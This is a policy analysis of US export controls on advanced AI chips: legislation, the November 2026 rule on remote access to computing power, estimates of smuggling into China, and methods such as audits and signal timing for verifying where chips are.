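The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further. It divided the world into three tiers: close allies with few restrictions, arms-embargoed countries with almost no access, and a large middle group with national quotas. A typical middle-tier country could have imported chips totaling 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, in addition to any allowed under special exemptions. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and US allies protested,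 as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026 and noted that it had "never been enforced".

That announcement unintentionally left exporters unsure for a year whether the 2023 parent-company requirement, a basic part of the system, had lapsed too, because the Diffusion Rule had moved most of it into a different part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance to settle the question, confirming that foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China, other D:5 countries or Macau had needed a licence all along (CM Trade Law, 2026).

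President Trump had meanwhile loosened the controls on sales to China itself. In December 2025 he allowed sales of the H200 there in return for 25% of the revenue, and the January 2026 rule set the terms. Supporters argued that strict licensing could protect security without giving the Chinese market to local rivals, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). From December to May the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, The Straits Times reports. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, testified that Nvidia had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies to comment on the draft conditions and had passed their comments on to US officials, according to the same article. It is unclear whether the officials adopted any of them.

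The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. It added five countries to the licence list, restricted the rental of chips abroad and set stricter requirements for factories that make chips to order. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them, perhaps through a front company. The bureau already required these factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent is in a country where AI chips need a licence.

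### The bills in the 2026 defence package

In four years the US executive branch has tightened these controls, extended them to much of the world, abandoned that extension, relaxed the limits on China and then tightened others. Two bills would put more of the policy into law, so that a president could not change it alone.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, borrowing from the way Congress reviews large arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China and other listed countries, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for the bill, as Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

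Congress's power to block sales is limited, because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the sales went ahead. Advance notice would still make it harder to approve sales quietly.

Later versions add an outright ban, which would matter more. The U.S. Senate bill covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the House bill also covers chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which would include the H20. PolicyRisk says the Senate bill puts chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more in a "restricted" class. An H200 would need a licence, while a B200 would fall in the restricted class and be banned. As of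 early December 2026, the negotiated version aimed to keep chips in the B200's class out of China for at least 18 months.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but its factories can produce fairly advanced chips on older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing each layer several times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill, as introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of deep ultraviolet machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers.

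Much of this equipment comes from Dutch and Japanese companies, so the bill puts pressure on their governments, which would have 150 days to match the US restrictions. After that, the bureau would have to claim authority over every chipmaking tool those companies build with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to deny rivals equipment that they cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). US toolmakers also have a commercial interest in the bill, because they lose Chinese orders to foreign competitors when only the United States restricts sales. But the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government would be giving up a lot of trade by matching the restrictions.

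Lawmakers have attached both bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Supporters of chip controls did the same in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve US customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final package after Nvidia lobbied against it and the White House opposed it.

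The House passed its defence bill, which had no comparable chip provisions, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November the Senate's version contained both bills and a third, the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after sale. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had not endorsed the bills but had suggested changes to them.

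On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, that the last congressional leader whose consent the bills needed had given it the day before. The negotiators had softened one part of the MATCH Act so that foreign toolmakers could continue to service restricted machines in China with the US government's permission. As of 4 December, the final text was not public and both chambers still had to vote on it, so any description of the Acts' requirements needs checking against the text Congress adopts. If this attempt to pass the bills fails, Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* predicts that stricter controls will be high on the agenda in 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers.

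### Chinese output and computing power

Estimates of China's own chip production are poor. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, puts Huawei's shipments within China at 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but gives no source. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The two counts may cover different chips, and Huawei may have shipped some from stock, but the figures are still too far apart to support a confident claim about Chinese capacity.

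Suppose the higher figure is right and every Huawei chip matches an H100, which is generous. Huawei then added fewer than 600,000 H100-equivalents in six months, while Broadcom shipped two million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei's growth of about 90% in a year was also slower than the world's, which at a doubling every nine months comes to about 150%. (Huawei's newer chips may be more powerful than its older ones, in which case its computing power grew faster than its chip count.)

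Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. This is the company's own figure, and he gave it while arguing against the controls. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

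US rules explain only part of this decline, because the Chinese government also steers buyers towards local chips. In late 2025 it reportedly told data centres that had received state money to use only domestic chips. Chinese technology companies still seem to have wanted American chips, since they commented on the US licence conditions.

Chinese companies had 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about one million H100-equivalents. By May 2026, the US government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to them, which would almost double that stock if all the chips were H200s and were delivered. Deliveries were probably lower, since buyers don't have to purchase the chips approved for sale.

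The size of the gap gives a rough idea of the time that controls can buy. If both sides' computing power doubles every nine months, the follower's lag is:

lag in months ≈ 9 × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ follower's computing power)

The five largest US owners hold 71% of world capacity and China holds 5%, which implies that China lags by about 34 months. Counting smuggled chips raises China's share to 8% and shortens the lag to about 28 months. On the same assumption, halving a rival's computing power adds nine months to its lag, and doubling it removes nine. The H200 approvals, if fully used, could therefore have undone most of a year's delay.

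A lag in hardware does not produce an equally large lag in models. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, which trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Chinese developers can learn from published methods, train on the outputs of American models and rent chips abroad. American companies also use much of their computing capacity to serve customers. The hardware gap may affect how many copies of a model each side can run more than how good its best model is.

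### Delay or substitution

Supporters of the controls say the restrictions preserve a lead at a critical time. A country with more computing power can run more experiments and put more AI systems to work, including in its military. Even a temporary advantage could be valuable if governments use it to improve their defences or negotiate from strength. Supporters also argue that Chinese chipmakers would have grown even without the controls, because Beijing had been subsidising them heavily since 2014, and that the controls have made their progress slower and more expensive.

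Opponents reply that shutting Nvidia out of China creates a competitor, because it gives Huawei a protected home market in which to build scale and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against further restrictions. Lost sales also leave American companies with less money for research. A country that builds its data centres around Huawei's chips is likely to adopt Chinese software and services too, and will find it expensive to switch back.

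The Townhall article supports this with the history of commercial satellites. In 1998 Congress put them under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built a supply chain without American parts and advertised their satellites as free of US arms-export rules. The author voted for the law and now thinks it weakened the US industry.

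The comparison is limited because the satellite rules applied to customers everywhere, including allies, and European companies could already build competitive satellites. By contrast, most buyers of AI chips outside China can still get American ones, and Huawei cannot use TSMC's factories. The precedent is a better argument against the Diffusion Rule, which gave dozens of friendly countries a reason to look for another supplier, than against controls on China alone.

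The argument about lost revenue also depends on whether chips are scarce. While they are, Nvidia can sell an H200 barred from China to a buyer elsewhere, and it loses little. The January 2026 rule was written for a market like this, since it required exporters to show that US customers would not have to wait for chips. If supply catches up with demand, a closed Chinese market will cost Nvidia much more.

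The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips sold to China replace Huawei's or add to them. If Huawei has unsold chips, a sale by Nvidia takes away revenue that Huawei could have spent on improving its products. If Huawei sells everything it can make, the same sale leaves its output unchanged and gives China more computing power. In that case, blocking American chips slows China now and does little to speed up Huawei, because Huawei already has enough orders.

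Huawei's chip shipments rose by about 90% in the first half of 2026, by the Townhall figures, even though Washington was approving H200 sales throughout. If American chips simply replaced Chinese ones, shipments should have stalled. The rise suggests factory capacity was the main limit on Huawei's shipments, though Beijing's pressure to buy local chips would also have raised them, and the figures are uncertain.

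Huawei's order book would be better evidence. Long waiting times would show that supply is the limit, while discounts and idle production lines would suggest that Huawei lacks buyers. Comparing the price of renting an H100 in China with the price elsewhere would show how scarce computing power is in China. Huawei's sales outside China would test the claim about influence, because a protected home market threatens American companies abroad only if Huawei can make enough chips to export.

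Controls on chipmaking equipment address the substitution argument, because a protected market helps Huawei only if its suppliers can expand. But these controls could also encourage substitution by speeding up China's work on its own lithography machines. Building such machines takes much longer than designing a chip, so controls on equipment may delay China longer than controls on chips alone. To judge their effect, a government would have to compare how many usable chips Chinese factories get from each silicon wafer, and how many of their tools are Chinese-made, before and after the restrictions take effect.

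## Restricting the rental of computing power

Controls on chip sales apply when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, and a rental may involve neither. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and a company in Beijing rents them. The company logs in over the internet, uploads its code and training data, runs the job and downloads the finished weights. The chips never leave Malaysia, which until November 2026 was not on the list of countries where AI chips needed a US licence.

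In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to US export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. The bureau reasoned that the provider does not send the user any product, software or technology. Its October 2023 restriction on exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China left it unclear whether rentals were covered, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review. Some of those chips probably reached China illegally, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips that they could apparently rent legally.

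The bureau now claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. It reads the 2023 wording as covering chips that a Chinese company buys through someone else, and chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable, and the Wiley note states that export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. Even on the bureau's reading, a Chinese company could rent less than half of the computing power at a large site that someone else had bought and equipped.

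### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

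An exporter now needs a licence for advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the total processing performance of all the chips. As in the rules on sales, restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 arms-embargoed countries. Officials review these licence applications case by case, whereas most direct sales to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial.

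Exporters could have avoided a rule that depends on what they "know" by not asking, so the bureau expects them to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

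If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the limit after buying its chips, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers must warn buyers of this. The rule also covers customers in other countries who train models for a restricted company or supply it with models, so a Chinese developer cannot lawfully avoid the limit by having a Singaporean contractor rent the chips.

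Operators must count data centres together if they share work over a network as a unified whole, even if they are far apart. It is less clear whose use counts towards the limit. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to the combined access of all restricted companies, while Katten describes it as applying to the access of a single restricted company. If WilmerHale is right, two unrelated Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each would put a site over the limit.

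A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift.

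Commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, are exempt because the bureau considers them less dangerous. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system must only make recommendations, so one that also generates text or images does not qualify. Katten found that the exemption contradicts the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days. The exemption is also hard to enforce, because a customer can use the same chips to train a language model, and an operator who sees only power and network use may not notice the change.

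The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. Officials will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the bureau. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, their parents, the destination and the number and power of the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The bureau's summary names only the five countries, so anyone exporting to the Emirates should check the full text.

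### What the threshold allows

A data centre exceeds the limit with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, according to the National Law Review. That is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import in a year without a licence. The 758 H100s would draw only about 1.5 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. In May 2025 the bureau had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 5,000 H100s.

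The limit is on speed, so what a customer can train depends on how long it keeps renting:

training FLOP ≈ aggregate TPP × 10¹² ÷ bit length × utilisation × seconds

With 16-bit operations and 40% utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice), 12,000,000 aggregate TPP gives 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. In 90 days, a customer could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model of 70 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens. In a year, it could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model of 100 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens.

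| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 19 days |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| One trillion weights on ten trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 years |
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

These times could be shorter. Training with 8-bit numbers can double the operations per second without changing the TPP. Better methods matter more: if the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year, a model as good as GPT-4 would, three years later, take this cluster about a month. (Small developers may not get the full benefit of those improvements.)

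Even so, 758 H100s cannot train a frontier model. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was using about 800 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The limit still allows fine-tuning an open model, distillation, experiments and running a fairly large service. At the same utilisation, the cluster could produce about 13 million answers of a thousand tokens each per day from a trillion-weight model, although memory speed would reduce that in practice.

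### Splitting an order

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a company can stay under it by renting from several unconnected providers. Renting 700 H100s from each of ten such providers would not exceed the limit, but the company could do 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than training GPT-4 took.

Splitting one model's training across ten sites requires methods such as DiLoCo, which are harder to run. It might also turn the sites into linked data centres, though each provider would see only its own part of the work. The company could avoid both problems by using each site for separate experiments or to serve users. It would also do better to choose large providers, because if it took 700 of the 1,000 chips at a small site, it would be the main user, and the older 50% test could require a licence whatever the total.

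A customer could also use shell companies to split its rental within one provider. Two firms with different names and directors could each rent 500 H100s for the same Chinese parent. The rule counts indirect ownership and control to prevent this, but a data centre learns about a company's owners mainly from documents that the company supplies. The rule assigns nobody to compare records across many providers, though someone who did would have a better chance of spotting the pattern, for instance if several new companies used the same bank account or ran the same software.

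### Checking cloud customers

A know-your-customer check for computing power resembles the one a bank makes before opening an account. The provider first confirms that the customer exists by checking its company registration, address and means of payment. It then identifies the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. A recently formed company that has no website or staff but can pay to rent hundreds of chips deserves a closer look.

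The provider also asks what the customer will use the chips for and whether it will train models for anyone else. Katten recommends that contracts forbid use or resale by restricted companies and give the provider the right to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises providers to add up the computing power that each group of related customers uses across linked sites. For example, if a Singaporean company orders 500 H100s (about 7.9 million TPP) and a sister company already rents 300 at a linked site, the group's total is 12.7 million TPP. The provider then needs a licence if the two companies' common parent is Chinese.

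Once the customer is using the chips, the provider can look for signs of a large training run. Training usually keeps hundreds of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world. Traffic to a public service, by contrast, rises and falls with the time of day. The provider can see much of this from billing, power and network records without opening any customer files, but it cannot tell from them whose model it is or what the model can do. To find out, it would have to read the customer's code or data, which encryption may prevent and confidentiality agreements usually forbid.

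Colocation companies know even less about who uses the servers they house. They provide the building, power and cooling, while their tenants install the servers and may rent them out. A colocation company may know how much electricity a tenant uses but not who the tenant's customers are. To check those customers properly, it would have to require its tenants to do the checks and hand over the results.

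The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a wider check. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that he had issued in 2021.

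### Doubts about legal authority

WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the export rules, lets the bureau regulate a foreign company that sells computing time rather than chips. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote use through cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law as of 18 November 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

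The bureau could answer that it is still regulating chips, since the rule applies to their export and to later changes in their use. That argument is strongest when a company ships new chips to a site that already serves Chinese customers, and weaker when an operator signs a new customer for chips it has owned for years. The Remote Access Security Act would give the rule a firmer legal basis, which would matter most for chips that operators already own.

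### Host countries and their objections

US officials depend on governments abroad to find out what happens in foreign data centres. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects and plans to tell all of them to comply once Washington formally sends its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has promised a law requiring data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the requirement to declare chips will cover only those under US export controls. The ministry is also collecting information on customers but does not yet have details of those based in China. The government expects to put a separate data-centre bill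 before parliament in 2027, after the 90-day period ends.

Figures on chips and electricity would help an inspector judge whether a site holds the chips it declared, but only customer records show who rents them. Operators had never had to disclose such records, and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, suggests a secure reporting system that would let the authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. This would address much of the objection about privacy, although customers would have to trust the Malaysian government and perhaps the American one.

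Host countries also worry about investment. In the worst case estimated by the bank CIMB, the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effect, saying that most large cloud companies in the country are Western and use the capacity themselves. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Johari told Reuters the rules would give investors "clear direction".

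Both ministers have reason to sound confident while they negotiate with Washington, and the national figure does not show which companies would lose money. American cloud companies can bring chips into Malaysia without the new country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Local firms that built data centres for Chinese customers would lose the most. The bureau has also said it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, so refusing to cooperate could cost a host country more than the lost rentals.

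Cloud firms could argue that renting chips to Chinese companies is safer than selling them, because a provider can monitor how much a customer uses and cut it off at once, while a chip sold to China is hard to recover. The argument is sound for a customer that uses rented chips to run a model, because its service stops when the rental ends. It is weaker for training, since a customer that has downloaded its finished weights no longer needs the provider. US policy has not consistently treated renting as safer. By May 2026, Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, more than a thousand times the number of H100s that now triggers the rental rule.

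## Finding out where chips are after they are sold

Limits on the sale and rental of chips work only if the chips stay where their buyers said they would be. A server may pass from its maker to a reseller, a cloud company and then another customer, often in different countries. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold item to a buyer, place or use that the licence or rule forbids. According to TechSpot, the Bureau of Industry and Security has had no information of its own about where exported AI chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the bureau's poor record against smuggling partly to a severe shortage of resources.

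### Estimates of smuggling into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of all the computing power in China at the end of 2025. The estimate covers only chips that physically moved to China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Every smuggled chip must leave the lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both the supply side and the demand side. On the supply side, it listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

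In a rough version of the calculation, the total depends heavily on the detection rate. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Counting three quarters of the Super Micro figure and half of the Megaspeed figure (the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges), and adding the smaller cases, gives about 190,000. If 80% of that is accurate, about 150,000 reached China. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, a detection rate of 25%, the total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000.

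Epoch AI's own simulation repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain number and gave a median of 530,000. Its central detection rate of 25% is based on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to catch.

On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, whose reported volumes ranged from a few dozen chips to single orders of 2,000. This method gave a median of 700,000, and a blend of the two methods gave 660,000.

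Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended it to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
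| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the demand side. Part of the original evidence came from CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

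Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they classify goods, so the gap is only suggestive.

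Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list, in which the alleged cases alone come to about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, although courts have not tested most of these allegations.

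### Alleged diversion and failed inspections

The largest case involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allege that the servers went to a front company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI reads the indictment as explicitly tracing only $510 million worth to China. Nvidia denied any knowledge of the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

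Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under criminal investigation. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or with lawful buyers, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many were smuggled ranges from none to all of them. Megaspeed has said it complies with export law.

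In a similar case, US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Only one entry in Epoch AI's list is based on a plea deal, and it covers 1,776 H100s, or less than 1% of the total.

Some of these chips had already been through checks. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites reports that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming labeled other machines with the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. Another broker's $120 million order was so large that it prompted a visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips as diverted.

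Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed a long supply chain in which server makers, not Nvidia, sell the finished machines. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports him as saying that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, and that Nvidia was still investigating but had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

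The response to Megaspeed was slow. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not ask for Nvidia's sales records until May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to International Business Times UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. A better count of chips would not have helped much while Nvidia kept selling to the company.

Insiders may notice a diversion before inspectors do. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bureau would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed House approval.

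### On-site audits

An inspector does not need to examine every server to find out whether many are missing. If a fraction p is missing, a random check has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong, and n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server, the inspector needs:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of servers missing | Checks needed | Chips missing at a site with 10,000 eight-chip servers |
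|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 80 |
| 1% | 299 | 800 |
| 5% | 59 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 8,000 |
| 37% | 7 | 29,600 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of servers missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, although very small sites need fewer because an inspector does not check the same server twice. A large site can therefore lose many chips before a fixed number of checks is likely to detect the loss. At a site with 10,000 servers, a 1% loss is 100 servers, or 800 chips, which is more than the 758 H100s that trigger the rental rule.

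Inspectors must pick serial numbers from the seller's records and ask the operator to produce those machines. If they choose from the machines in the room, they will never find one missing. The alleged gap at Megaspeed was about 37% of its imports, so checking seven serial numbers from the seller's records would probably have exposed it, provided that inspectors could visit all of its sites and trust the serial numbers.

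A label is easy to copy, but each recent AI chip also contains a unique secret key. The inspector can send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with its key, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records. A different chip with a copied label would fail this test. Unannounced visits would also give smugglers less time to prepare.

Audits need only modest labour. Checking 300 servers at each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects would mean about 35,000 checks. At ten checks an hour, two inspectors could finish in about a year, plus travel. Getting permission to enter is harder, since American officials need the consent of the host government and the operator. An audit also shows only where the chips were that day, and an operator could ship them out the next week.

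### The owner's attestation

A government can instead ask the owner to declare regularly that it still has all its chips. This is cheap and needs no foreign inspectors, but a front company that lied when ordering the chips can just as easily file a false declaration.

Attestation works better for a large company that runs its own data centres and would lose far more from a false statement than it could gain by selling a few thousand chips. If Microsoft owns, operates and repairs the servers at a site in Johor, its declaration is good evidence of where the chips are. A new reseller with no other business has much less to lose from a false declaration.

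### Timing a signal

A chip's distance from a known place can also be checked over a network. A trusted computer, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which covers 100 kilometres out and back in a millisecond:

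maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, might reply in three. A three-millisecond reply shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server, which rules out China. Cable detours and equipment delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is.

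The 26-millisecond limit is based on the speed of signals in fibre. Radio and laser signals travel about 50% faster through air or space, so a reply from Shenzhen could in principle arrive in just over 17 milliseconds. A regulator could set the limit at 15 milliseconds to be safe, and chips in Johor would still pass easily.

A slow reply does little to establish where a chip is. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, an area that includes Malaysia and southern China. Regulators therefore need servers close to the approved sites, especially near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. TechSpot cites the former engineer Tim Fist as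 saying that the method can identify the country.

To fake a location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the landmark server. Forwarding the server's messages to the real chip in China would not work, because the extra distance would add a noticeable delay. The method is therefore only as secure as the key. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticises an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act for not specifying how to verify a location if someone compromises the chip's secure area, or what happens to users who send false signals.

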